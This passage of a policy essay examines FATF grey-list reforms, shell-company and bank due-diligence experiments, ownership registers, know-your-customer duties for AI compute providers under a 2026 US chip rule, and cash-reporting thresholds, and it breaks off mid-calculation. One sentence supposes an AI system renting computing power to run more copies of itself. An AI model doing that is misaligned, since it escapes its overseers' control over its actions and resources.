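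Many items on a FATF action plan require action as well as legislation, which makes the removal test harder to game. Bulgaria, for example, had to improve how it investigates and prosecutes laundering and pursue confiscation as a policy. But even these items measure what officials do. No plan requires a country to show that less dirty money passes through it, because nobody could verify that. A country can also relapse once removal ends the pressure, and then return to the list. Azinge-Egbiri and co-authors (2025) describe cycles of superficial compliance.

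### Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey

#### Pakistan

Pakistan had spent three years on the grey list before FATF put it back in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. FATF added seven more in 2021, after a critical regional evaluation, and removed Pakistan in October 2022. The evaluation had found Pakistan compliant or largely compliant with only 10 of the 40 standards. Three years after the evaluation, the number was 38, one of the largest improvements any country has made on paper. The evaluators had also rated Pakistan "low" on 10 of the 11 effectiveness outcomes, and the follow-up reports contained no new ratings for these.

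The plan did lead Pakistan to prosecute people it had long left alone. In 2020 courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. In 2022 a court convicted Sajid Mir, whom the United States and India accuse of planning the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Pakistani officials had earlier suggested that Mir was dead. News of his conviction emerged within days of FATF's decision to send the inspection team that would clear Pakistan for removal from the list.

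The timing suggests that Pakistan convicted Mir to get off the list. If so, the list achieved what years of American and Indian demands had not. It is less clear whether the list changed how Pakistan treats militants. FATF can easily notice a few convictions of famous men, but they are weak evidence of how Pakistan treats hundreds of less prominent fundraisers.

#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates left the list in February 2024, after less than two years. FATF credited it with more investigations and prosecutions, more requests to foreign governments for evidence, and penalties for businesses that broke the rules. These can all be counted and had been rare in the country before, but they show effort more than success. A rise in requests for evidence, for example, does not show how much criminal money remains in Dubai's property market.

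In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked the European Commission's attempt to take the country off the EU's own high-risk list, and the Commission did not succeed until 2025. In May 2024 *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation by a group of news organisations, used leaked property records to identify homes belonging to alleged criminals and people under sanctions. But the records came mainly from 2020 and 2022, so they show how serious the problem was around the time of the listing, not whether the reforms failed.

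#### Turkey

In December 2020, a year after a critical evaluation, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but much of it amended other laws, including the one on associations. It let the interior ministry suspend charity officers facing prosecution for terrorism, an accusation Turkish prosecutors had often made against activists and journalists. FATF's standard called for measures aimed at the charities most at risk, and FATF later told Turkey not to disrupt legitimate ones.

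Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates took steps they might have preferred to avoid, whereas Turkey's law gave its government a power it could use against its critics. The law did not keep Turkey off the grey list, where it stayed from October 2021 to June 2024. In 2023 FATF rewrote its standard on charities to require focused and proportionate measures, but this did not compensate charities that had already lost staff or money under such laws.

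FATF got all three countries to pass more laws and carry out at least some real enforcement. The reforms seem most convincing where they were politically difficult for the government, as when Pakistan prosecuted men it had previously tolerated. It is much harder to tell whether any of the reforms reduced crime.

### Do the reforms reduce crime?

The most careful study of whether these reforms work, by Fracassi and colleagues, compared countries going through a FATF evaluation with countries that were not, and followed them for four years. FATF sets the order of its evaluations years in advance, so the timing of a country's evaluation has little to do with how much crime it has that year. In the evaluated countries, detected money laundering rose by 31 percent (37 percent in another version of the paper). Trade fell by 3.7 percent, but less in countries whose rules became more like those of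 their trading partners, and foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent.

A rise in detected cases is not necessarily a sign of success, because detection depends on both the amount of crime and the quality of the policing. Suppose a country used to detect 100 of its 2,000 laundering cases a year. Detections could rise 31 percent, to 131, because police caught a larger share of the cases or because there was more laundering to catch.

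| What happened | Laundering cases | Share detected | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Police improved and crime did not change | 2,000 | 6.6% | 131 |
| Police improved and some launderers gave up | 1,600 | 8.2% | 131 |
| Police did not improve and crime grew | 2,620 | 5% | 131 |

The statistics would be identical in the third row, where the evaluation worked best, and the fourth, where it failed. The fourth is unlikely as a general explanation, because a scheduled evaluation should not cause a wave of laundering. To choose between the other two, we would need to know how much laundering went undetected.

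The researchers therefore also looked at the crimes that produce the money, using data such as drug prices, addiction treatment and trafficking convictions. They found no measurable effect on trafficking, corruption or fraud, but they point out that this doesn't prove there was none. The data are poor, four years may be too short, and a policy that deters some crimes while uncovering others can leave the recorded total unchanged.

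Estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities seize are also discouraging. Those collected by Fracassi and colleagues range from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. They also cite an estimate of $3.1 trillion in illicit funds in 2023, which would put seizures between $3 billion and $34 billion. Businesses spend an estimated $200 billion to $400 billion a year complying with anti-money-laundering rules, at least about six times as much.

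But the rules may still be worth their cost, because seizure figures leave out any crime the rules prevent. If there would be 10 percent more illicit money without them, the rules prevent $310 billion of it a year, far more than authorities seize. If there would be 0.5 percent more, they prevent about $16 billion. No one can reliably tell which is closer, because that would mean comparing today's world with one in which banks made no checks. The low seizure figures therefore show that criminals keep nearly all the money they make, but not how much more they would make without the rules.

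#### Terrorism after listing

Terrorist attacks are easier to count than laundering. Insight Threat Intelligence, a Canadian consultancy, describes preliminary results from doctoral research that related FATF listing to the number of attacks and casualties three years later, using data up to 2018. Terrorism later increased in listed countries, and the result was statistically significant in seven of eight models. The models controlled for earlier attacks, type of government, regulatory quality and remittances.

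These findings don't show that listing causes terrorism. FATF is more likely to list a country where militants raise money easily, and such a country may be getting worse for reasons these variables don't capture, such as a war in a neighboring country. Most attacks also cost little, so better bank supervision might not stop them. Still, this pattern would be unlikely if FATF's reforms greatly reduced terrorism within three years. The consultancy considers the findings a starting point and does not argue for abandoning the lists.

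### Assurances about chips

A government that wants American chips can also offer laws, permits and promises. After the November rule, Singapore said that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). BIS also sought assurances of this kind under the Diffusion Rule. They have some value, because a government that has made a public promise will find it awkward to ignore a smuggling case, but a government can give them sincerely without knowing what is inside its data centres.

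Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Smugglers will evade the requirement by describing the servers as something else or not declaring them. The permit also does not cover remote rental, so barred users could still rent the computing power even if every shipment had a permit.

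Security certificates have a similar weakness. An auditor for ISO 27001, a common information security standard, checks whether a data centre has identified its risks and follows suitable procedures. This is useful against hackers, but the auditor does not have to count the chips or find out who ultimately owns a tenant.

These documents are the compute equivalent of technical compliance, and BIS could ask for evidence closer to effectiveness.

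| Evidence on paper | How it can mislead | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Import and export permits | Smugglers don't apply | Whether the chips on the import records are still in the building |
| Security certificate | It does not cover who the tenants are | A sample of tenants, traced to their ultimate parents |
| Operator's statement that it serves few Chinese customers | The operator may be lying or may not know | Usage logs and electricity bills, compared with the contracts |
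| Government's promise to enforce the rules | It may have no inspectors | Number of unannounced visits, and what happened after a failed one |

Counting chips is the easiest of these checks, because each chip has a serial number and inspectors can check a random sample. If 500 of the 10,000 chips a data centre should have are missing, an inspector who looks for 100 randomly chosen serial numbers has only about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding them all. If only 100 chips are missing, that chance rises to about 37 percent, and the inspector would have to look for 300 serial numbers to bring it down to 5 percent. Two or three people could probably check that many in a few days.

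An operator can cheat on this test too. With a week's notice, it could borrow chips from another site or put false labels on old ones. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and read each serial number electronically from the chip itself. A chip count also does not detect remote use, so usage records matter more for data centres with foreign tenants. But it measures diversion directly, and no one has a comparable way to count the criminal money in a bank. BIS could therefore offer the five countries a removal test based on results, such as two years of random inspections in which fewer than 1 percent of chips were missing.

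Malaysia may soon show how much such details matter. In March 2025 it said it had investigated alleged shipments of advanced Nvidia chips and found no evidence of them, according to Taipei Times (2025). The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, has now announced another review, which will examine whether chips brought into or through the country were re-exported and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law, as Alhadjri and Zain report. If this review also finds nothing, there may have been little smuggling, or officials may not have searched thoroughly. Washington would have more reason to believe there was little smuggling if Malaysia published how many data centres its officials entered, how many serial numbers they checked and how many chips they could not find.

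## Can a provider find out who its customer really is?

An inspector can confirm that every chip is where it should be without knowing whose code is running on it. The November 2026 rule leaves that to the data centre, which must find out where its customers' corporate groups are headquartered. Banks have had a similar duty for decades. Evidence from finance suggests that a provider can check a customer's identity fairly easily if it tries, but will often fail to find an owner who wants to stay hidden.

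### The shell-company experiment

A shell company does no business of its own, but it can open a bank account, own a house or sign a contract with a data centre. An agent can set one up online within hours or days, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. FATF's standards require authorities to be able to trace a company to its beneficial owner, so the agent should ask for proof of identity. In many countries nobody regulates these agents.

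In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries to test whether agents ask who their customers are. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the results for 7,146 of these approaches, made around 2010 and 2011.

The researchers found the agents through web searches, and nearly half were in the United States. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company to limit legal liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need to send. If an agent didn't mention documents, the researchers wrote again to ask. They approached each agent twice, at least three months apart, and used proxy servers to hide that all the emails came from the United States.

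They also chose at random which version of the email each agent received. The ordinary version came from a consultant in a low-risk country. In other versions, the consultant's nationality and line of work hinted at terrorism or corruption, or he mentioned the US tax authority, or he offered to pay a premium. Because of the random assignment, any difference in the replies must come from the wording or from chance, not from the kind of agent who received each version.

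| Agent's response | 2010–11, % of approaches | 2020–21, % of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Refused the customer | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Asked for a certified copy of an identity document | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7 | 10.0 |

In the first round, 22 percent of the agents who replied asked for no identification. About half asked for some document, and only half of those asked for a certified copy. (The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.)

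When the email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the tax authority, fewer agents offered an anonymous company, but fewer also asked for proper documents, according to AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). Presumably more of them didn't reply. An offer to pay a premium, which ought to make an agent suspicious, made agents less likely to follow the rules. Findley and colleagues conclude that, overall, agents took remarkably little notice of how risky a customer looked.

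### What the experiment says about country tiers

Agents in tax havens did better than those in most rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in the havens to get one offer of an anonymous company, against about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes most of FATF's founders. Agents in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States did especially badly.

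The American result depends on whether one includes agents who didn't reply or refused. Agents there ignored 78 percent of the emails, perhaps because many of them only serve local customers. The researchers count silence as a pass, so by their measure about one American approach in 11 produced an offer of an anonymous company, close to the average elsewhere. But of the 660 replies, 324 were refusals, 62 asked for an identity document and 274 offered a company without one. American agents who were willing to do business therefore asked for no identification about four times in five.

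Havens probably did well because rich countries had pressed them to tighten their laws, though rich countries did not always do the same at home. Findley and colleagues compared the experiment's results with a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 countries and territories, and found that the havens went from having some of the laxest laws in 2000 to some of the strictest by 2015. But differences in the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how well agents complied, and American agents did much worse than American law would suggest.

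A bank that went by reputation would therefore examine a Cayman Islands company closely and accept a Delaware company with little scrutiny, which on this evidence is the wrong way round. The experiment measured only one control, so it doesn't show that the Cayman Islands has less dirty money. FATF's assessors did notice the American problem and included it in their 2016 report, but a list that sorts whole countries can't show a weakness in one control. A provider that wants to use country information would do better to read each country's score for the control it relies on.

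Even a good country average gives limited protection, because a launderer needs only one careless agent. If one haven agent in 25 offers an anonymous company, and agents answer independently of each other, a customer who writes to 50 of them has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one offer (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). At one in ten, the chance is 99 percent. Finding an agent in the stricter group of countries would take the launderer perhaps an extra hour of emailing.

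Few companies can rent out a thousand advanced chips, so careful checks should achieve more in that market. With only 20 providers to try, the same two rates give chances of 56 and 88 percent.

### Banks and the second round

When the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, it made about 5,400 approaches, and the share of agents asking for no identification rose slightly. Findley and colleagues put little weight on this rise because the pool of agents had changed. The fall in requests for certified copies was larger, but the same caution applies. Findley and colleagues still find it hard to argue that ten more years of rules had improved matters.

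A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, so a careful bank could make up for a careless agent. A companion experiment, "Banking Bad", tested the checks on shell companies that want accounts by making roughly 13,000 further approaches. The banks were also insensitive to risk, contrary to the risk-based approach that FATF asks for. In 2019 FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

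These experiments used email, so a bank might have asked for more before opening an account. They are still stronger evidence than a survey, because few banks would admit to ignoring risk.

### Ownership registers in 2026

A passport copy identifies one person. If that person is a lawyer or a cousin acting for somebody else, the agent has done its job and still doesn't know who owns the company. Registers of beneficial owners are meant to solve this by making companies declare their owners to the government.

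Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016. For years it did not verify what owners entered, and Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and owners, which should remove invented names like these. But the checks only prove that the person named exists, so an owner can still hide by registering a cousin with a valid passport.

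In the European Union, the problem is getting access to the registers. The EU's top court ended general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds, and a 2024 directive restored it for people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists who investigate laundering. Banks can consult the registers as part of their legal duties. A data centre normally has no anti-money-laundering duties, so it would have to argue that checking where a tenant is headquartered counts as a legitimate interest.

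The United States has mostly stopped requiring companies to report who owns them. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The Treasury suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025 and ended it permanently in August 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported. The change took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026).

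Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. But the exemption depends on where a company was formed, so if a group in Shenzhen sets up a company in Delaware, that company counts as American and does not have to report its owners.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding owners and said that dropping it would not compromise national security. The burden was real, and a data centre in Johor loses little directly because the database was never public, but American investigators lose more. If they trace a shipment of chips to a Delaware company, they now have to get the owner's name from its bank or agent, or through a court order, and the experiment suggests that the agent may never have asked for it.

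Three months later the Treasury wrote the chip rule, under which foreign data centres are expected to find out who owns their tenants, including tenants with a Delaware company in their ownership chain.

### Plans for the cloud, 2023 and 2024

The idea of applying bank-style checks to computing power predates the November rule. In 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring this, but only for customers using enough compute to train a frontier model.

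Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set the threshold and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would verify customers above it, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would get staff who understood the subject, and would seek similar rules in other countries. Egan and Heim also suggested stopping blacklisted companies from renting above the threshold. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they thought would drive customers away from American companies and encourage China to build its own supply.

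They had another reason for wanting to know that each customer was a real legal entity. An AI system might one day try to rent computing power for itself, for example to run more copies of itself. An identity check would make that harder, though perhaps not by much, since the fictitious consultants in *Global Shell Games* received hundreds of emails offering them companies.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would require American providers of IaaS (rented computing power) to run a customer identification programme. A provider would have to find out which customers were foreign, record details such as their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and verify their identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would need their own programmes, and the American provider would have to drop any reseller that didn't comply. Providers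 would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The department does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. President Trump's January 2021 order on hackers who rent American servers called for the identification programme. The requirement for training reports came from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so that part of the legal basis is gone.

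The proposal would also have covered American companies' data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Without the proposal, a provider in Virginia has no comparable general duty to identify its Chinese customers.

### What a provider must find out now

#### The warning signs of May 2025

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it published a list of warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips or supply data centres. These included a buyer that had never bought such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, a missing or unsuitable address, no online presence, a refusal to say who would use the chips, and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling to run them. BIS told sellers to check when a new customer was founded and whether its parent company was in China or another arms-embargoed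 country. BIS warned in a separate notice that renting chips to Chinese parties to train AI models could need a licence if the provider knew the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Some of these signs describe most honest AI start-ups, which are young and have never bought chips. In an invented example, a provider has 200 applicants, 10 of which are fronts for barred companies. Nine of the fronts were founded after October 2022, but so were 95 of the 190 honest firms. If the provider went by age alone, it would suspect 104 applicants, 95 of them honest. Suppose it then asks those 104 for documents on their ultimate parent, and seven fronts and five honest firms fail to produce any. The documents are a far more useful test than age, but the provider has still missed three fronts and will turn away five honest firms unless it investigates further.

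#### Knowledge and headquarters

The warning signs are guidance, but ignoring them can have legal consequences. Officials can infer legal "knowledge" if an operator consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts, so one that ignored three warning signs would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales already requires some of this work. A licence under the rule requires the buyer to use what BIS calls "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

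The November rule covers more countries, since it uses the whole list of arms-embargoed countries plus Macau. It also covers more relationships, because BIS applies it to computing power that a data centre provides directly or indirectly "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places. If a Thai reseller rents 1,000 chips and passes them on to a company in Shanghai, the rule still covers the data centre operator, provided that the operator knows about the Shanghai company.

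BIS expects operators to look further into ownership than the legal test requires. If a Chinese fund holds 15 percent of a French start-up whose headquarters and ultimate parent are French, the stake alone does not bring the start-up under the rule. The operator should still find the stake and write down why it doesn't matter.

A tenant's ownership can also change. Morrison Foerster say that knowledge at the time of a transaction is what counts, but the control also covers later changes of use. If a Chinese group buys the French start-up halfway through a three-year contract, the data centre will begin serving a Chinese group even though no chips have moved. A check at signing would not catch this, so an operator needs a contract clause requiring the tenant to report a change of owner, and should also recheck ownership itself periodically.

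### A tenant with two holding companies

An imaginary animation company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor, which it says it needs for rendering films. That is 15.8 million TPP, well over the limit for Chinese groups. Its ownership looks like this:

1. A group with its headquarters in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in the British Virgin Islands.
2. The British Virgin Islands company owns 60 percent of a second holding company, in Delaware.
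3. The Delaware company owns 60 percent of the animation company.

Singaporean investors own the rest at each level.

| Check | What the operator does | What it finds | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Looks up the company in Singapore's register, verifies a director's passport, confirms the bank account | A real Singaporean company with a real Singaporean director | Any properly registered front passes |
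| Ownership | Asks for the shareholder records of each company in the chain, and compares them with registers and bank references | A majority owner in Shenzhen | Nominee shareholders, side agreements, forged records |
| Use | Looks at log-ins, network traffic and the pattern of work on the chips | Engineers in Shenzhen training a language model | Proxy servers, or a legitimate reason for the same pattern |

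A bank that stopped after the identity check would have done about as much as the better agents in *Global Shell Games*. It would have recorded the tenant as Singaporean, which is true but incomplete.

The ownership check can miss a parent that controls the customer through a chain of companies. Banks commonly ask about anybody who owns at least 25 percent of a company, a figure that FATF gives as an example. The Shenzhen group's share of the animation company's profits is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, so a clerk who multiplies the stakes will leave the group off the form. But the group has a majority at every level, so it can appoint the directors in the British Virgin Islands, who can appoint those in Delaware, who can appoint those in Singapore. That makes the group the ultimate parent, so the operator needs a licence.

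BIS tried a simple percentage test for a related problem in 2025, when it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own at least half. It then suspended the rule in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, a week before BIS released the remote-access rule. A fixed percentage is easier to apply than working out who is really in charge, but owners then know exactly how much to sell to avoid the restrictions.

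Suppose the Shenzhen group does cut its stake in the British Virgin Islands company to 45 percent, by selling 15 percent to a Singaporean friend who has promised to vote as the group wishes. Every document is now genuine, and none shows a Chinese majority. An operator has no power to question the friend or read his messages. Police do, but even they need time. Taiwan has opened 166 investigations into technology businesses with illegal Chinese ownership since 2020 and won at least 36 convictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*.

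Something similar may be happening with companies that appear to be American. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, describes a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to firms that are American-owned on paper but controlled by Chinese entities. Nvidia listed some of these firms as "preferred" or "elite" partners. American ownership has been more useful to such firms since November, because US-headquartered companies don't need the new licence for Malaysia and the other four countries.

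The check on use can help when the documents don't. Rendering a film splits into thousands of separate frames, and the chips working on them exchange little data. In a training run, all 1,000 chips exchange data constantly for weeks. An operator can see this difference in its network traffic without reading the tenant's files. It can also see where people log in from, unless they hide their location as the researchers did.

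Unusual use gives the operator a reason to ask who owns the tenant, but it doesn't prove the answer, since a Singaporean animation studio might have decided to train a model and hired engineers in Shenzhen to do it. Once the operator has seen the traffic, it can hardly deny being aware of a problem, so it has an incentive to install as little monitoring as possible. Export law discourages deliberately avoiding facts, but it is harder to say whether an operator that never bought monitoring software was doing that or saving money. BIS could settle this by stating which records a data centre has to keep.

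### Privacy, cost and displacement

Customers have good reasons not to want a provider inspecting their work. A hospital may be training on patients' scans, and a start-up's code may be its only asset. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can measure how much computing a customer does from billing records it already has. If the animation company runs its 1,000 H100s for 90 days, the bill shows 2.16 million chip-hours. Without opening any of the company's files, the provider can calculate that this comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of the chips' top speed.

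This reply works well for quantity, which their proposal mainly depended on. It works less well for the November rule, which also requires the operator to know who controls the customer and, to use the exemption for recommender systems, what the software does. Collecting passports and shareholder records also creates a risk of theft. The best protection is to demand the full file only from large customers and keep it only as long as an investigator might need it.

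Cost is a bigger problem for a cloud provider with thousands of small customers who sign up online than for one with a few large tenants. If all of a data centre's Chinese customers share the limit of 12 million TPP, 95 of them with eight H100s each would reach it. The provider would need to know where every customer is headquartered to work out their total. At an invented price of $50 per automated search, checking 5,000 customers would cost $250,000. Tracing owners by hand at $5,000 per customer would cost $25 million. A sensible provider would run the automated search on everyone and trace owners by hand only for large tenants and doubtful results. The banks in the experiment failed to follow this risk-based approach.

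The objection that customers will go elsewhere was strongest against the 2024 proposal, which would have burdened American providers and their resellers while a Malaysian competitor could have rented out the same Nvidia chips without asking customers any questions. Egan and Heim saw this danger and wanted other countries to adopt matching rules. The November rule addresses it by applying to the chips wherever they are, so a customer who dislikes the questions has to find a provider that uses Chinese chips or is willing to break American law.

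Enforcement is likely to be uneven, because the threat of losing future chips will work best on operators that are still growing. An operator whose data center is already full and who has no plans to expand has less to lose.

Some of the customers may not need to rent abroad. Kenyon reports that the US approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have been delivered, and they aren't all the same model. If they were all equivalent to H100s, they would be almost 1,200 times what a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese groups without a licence.

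## What happens when reporting depends on a size threshold?

With a size threshold, a provider does not have to investigate every small customer, but customers know how much they can do without attracting attention. American banks have had a reporting threshold for cash since 1972, and some customers have responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones. Banks must also report anything that looks suspicious, and the very large number of reports that results is a separate problem. The November 2026 chip rule has a size threshold that could encourage similar splitting, and a bill in Congress would let cloud providers report suspicions.

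### Cash reports and split deposits

When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report telling the Treasury's FinCEN who did it and on whose behalf, even if nothing seems wrong. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, notes that the limit has never risen with inflation, which would have brought it to about $72,880 in 2023. As a result, a rule written for unusually large sums now covers the weekend takings of a busy restaurant.

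Someone with $27,000 to hide could deposit $9,000 in cash on each of three days, and the bank would file no cash report. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even if the money was legally obtained. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add together a day's cash transactions if they know the transactions are by or for the same person. Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon then produce a report on $11,000. Daily totals don't catch the three $9,000 deposits, so the bank has to notice the pattern and report it as suspicious. If the customer uses three banks, each bank sees only one deposit, which looks ordinary.

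The offence has also caught people whose money was legal. In 2013 the US tax agency, the IRS, seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had kept her deposits small, but it later dropped the case. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in 2017 that the money came from a legal source in 91 percent of the structuring cases it examined. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A bank can see that a shop's deposits stay below $10,000, but not whether the shop is avoiding a report or just takes in $9,000 a day.

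### The "crying wolf" model

A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. It has a size limit too, of $2,000 or $5,000 depending on the situation, according to The Washington Times (2025), but the harder question for a bank is how suspicious a transaction has to be. The economist Előd Takáts modelled that decision in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In the model, banks monitor transactions and report some of them, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report laundering, but pays no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. It therefore files a report whenever

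chance of laundering × expected fine for missing it > cost of filing

Suppose a bank notices 1,000 unusual transactions. Twenty look very suspicious, and half of those are laundering. Another 180 look mildly suspicious, and each has a 5 percent chance of being laundering. The remaining 800 each have a 0.25 percent chance. That makes 21 expected cases of laundering. Each report costs the bank $100 to file, and investigators have time to look into 20 reports. They can't tell from the reports which transactions worried the bank most, so they choose at random.

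| Expected fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance is above | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 200 | 19 | about 2 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | fewer than 1 |

As the fine rises, the bank reports more of the laundering and the investigators find less of it. In the last row the bank reports everything, so it no longer has a reason to spend money working out which transactions are worse.

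Takáts suggested lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of filing to $1,000. With an expected fine of $10,000, the bank would again report only the 20 worst transactions.

The model's harshest conclusions about the system depend on its assumption that investigators can't rank the reports. Real reports include a written explanation, and police can search them by name, so a report that nobody reads this year may help if its subject later becomes a suspect. Extra reports therefore do much less harm in a searchable archive than they would among unsorted tips.

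### How many reports do investigators use?

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicion reports, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The yearly number of suspicion reports has grown by 12 percent since 2022, which fits Takáts's model but could also reflect more fraud or more payments. Ten filers produced about 45 percent of the suspicion reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

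The best figures on how often law enforcement uses these reports are for cash reports. GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's own portal to open about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies download the data into their own systems. Even with a sample of those systems included, agencies in 2023 opened less than 3 percent of the reports filed over the decade.

Agencies that use the archive nevertheless value it. They searched it more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, and FinCEN counts 2,795 people convicted in FBI cases who had links to bank reports. In almost 89 percent of the IRS's new criminal investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one report. But these figures overstate how decisive the reports are. With more than 26 million new reports a year, many people who run a business will be in the archive, so a match doesn't show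 that the report helped.

Bank filings started only 11.7 percent of the IRS's investigations. Of those, 89.3 percent started from suspicion reports and 9.2 percent from cash reports. Suspicion reports therefore started about 10 percent of all its investigations and cash reports about 1 percent, although banks file more than four cash reports for every suspicion report. On this evidence, a bank's judgement produces far more leads per report than a size limit does, even if the bank is too cautious.

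### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

Regulators do impose the penalties that Takáts worried about. FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in fines in the 2025 fiscal year across three cases, including TD Bank's, and none of the fines was for reporting too much.

FinCEN now wants banks to be less afraid of missing a single case. In October 2025, it and the bank regulators told banks that deposits close to $10,000 alone are not a reason to file a suspicious activity report, and that banks need not document every decision not to file. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a larger change. Once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN (2026)). In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that a bank can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction,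 as JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes.

In the model, this lowers the expected fine for one missed report while keeping a large penalty for a bank that barely tries. That seems right, if banks believe it. The duty to consult FinCEN may help by making it harder for a regulator to keep punishing what FinCEN has said it will tolerate.

A House bill, H.R. 1799, would raise the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $30,000, adjust it for inflation every five years, and raise some of the thresholds for reporting suspicious activity. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the bill passed committee 30 to 24 in January. A Senate bill from October 2025 would make the same change to the cash threshold.

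The main argument against a higher threshold is that small reports can matter. In 46 percent of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000. But the same person may have had larger reports too, or investigators may have learned nothing from the small one, so this doesn't show that a higher threshold would harm 46 percent of cases.

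FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold in areas that concern it. From April to September 2025, money transfer and currency exchange businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border had to report cash transactions above $200, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). In September 2026, FinCEN required certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). A $200 threshold makes splitting transactions very tedious, but it also means that a worker who sends $300 home is recorded in a government database.

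### What can a customer train with 12 million TPP?

Exceeding the chip rule's limit of 12 million TPP triggers a licence requirement, which is more serious than a report. An honest shopkeeper loses little when the bank reports a $12,000 deposit, but a data centre that crosses the limit may have to turn away a tenant, so it has a stronger reason to stay below.

How much that matters depends on what a Chinese company could train under the limit, which allows about 760 H100s. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers, so dividing the limit by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

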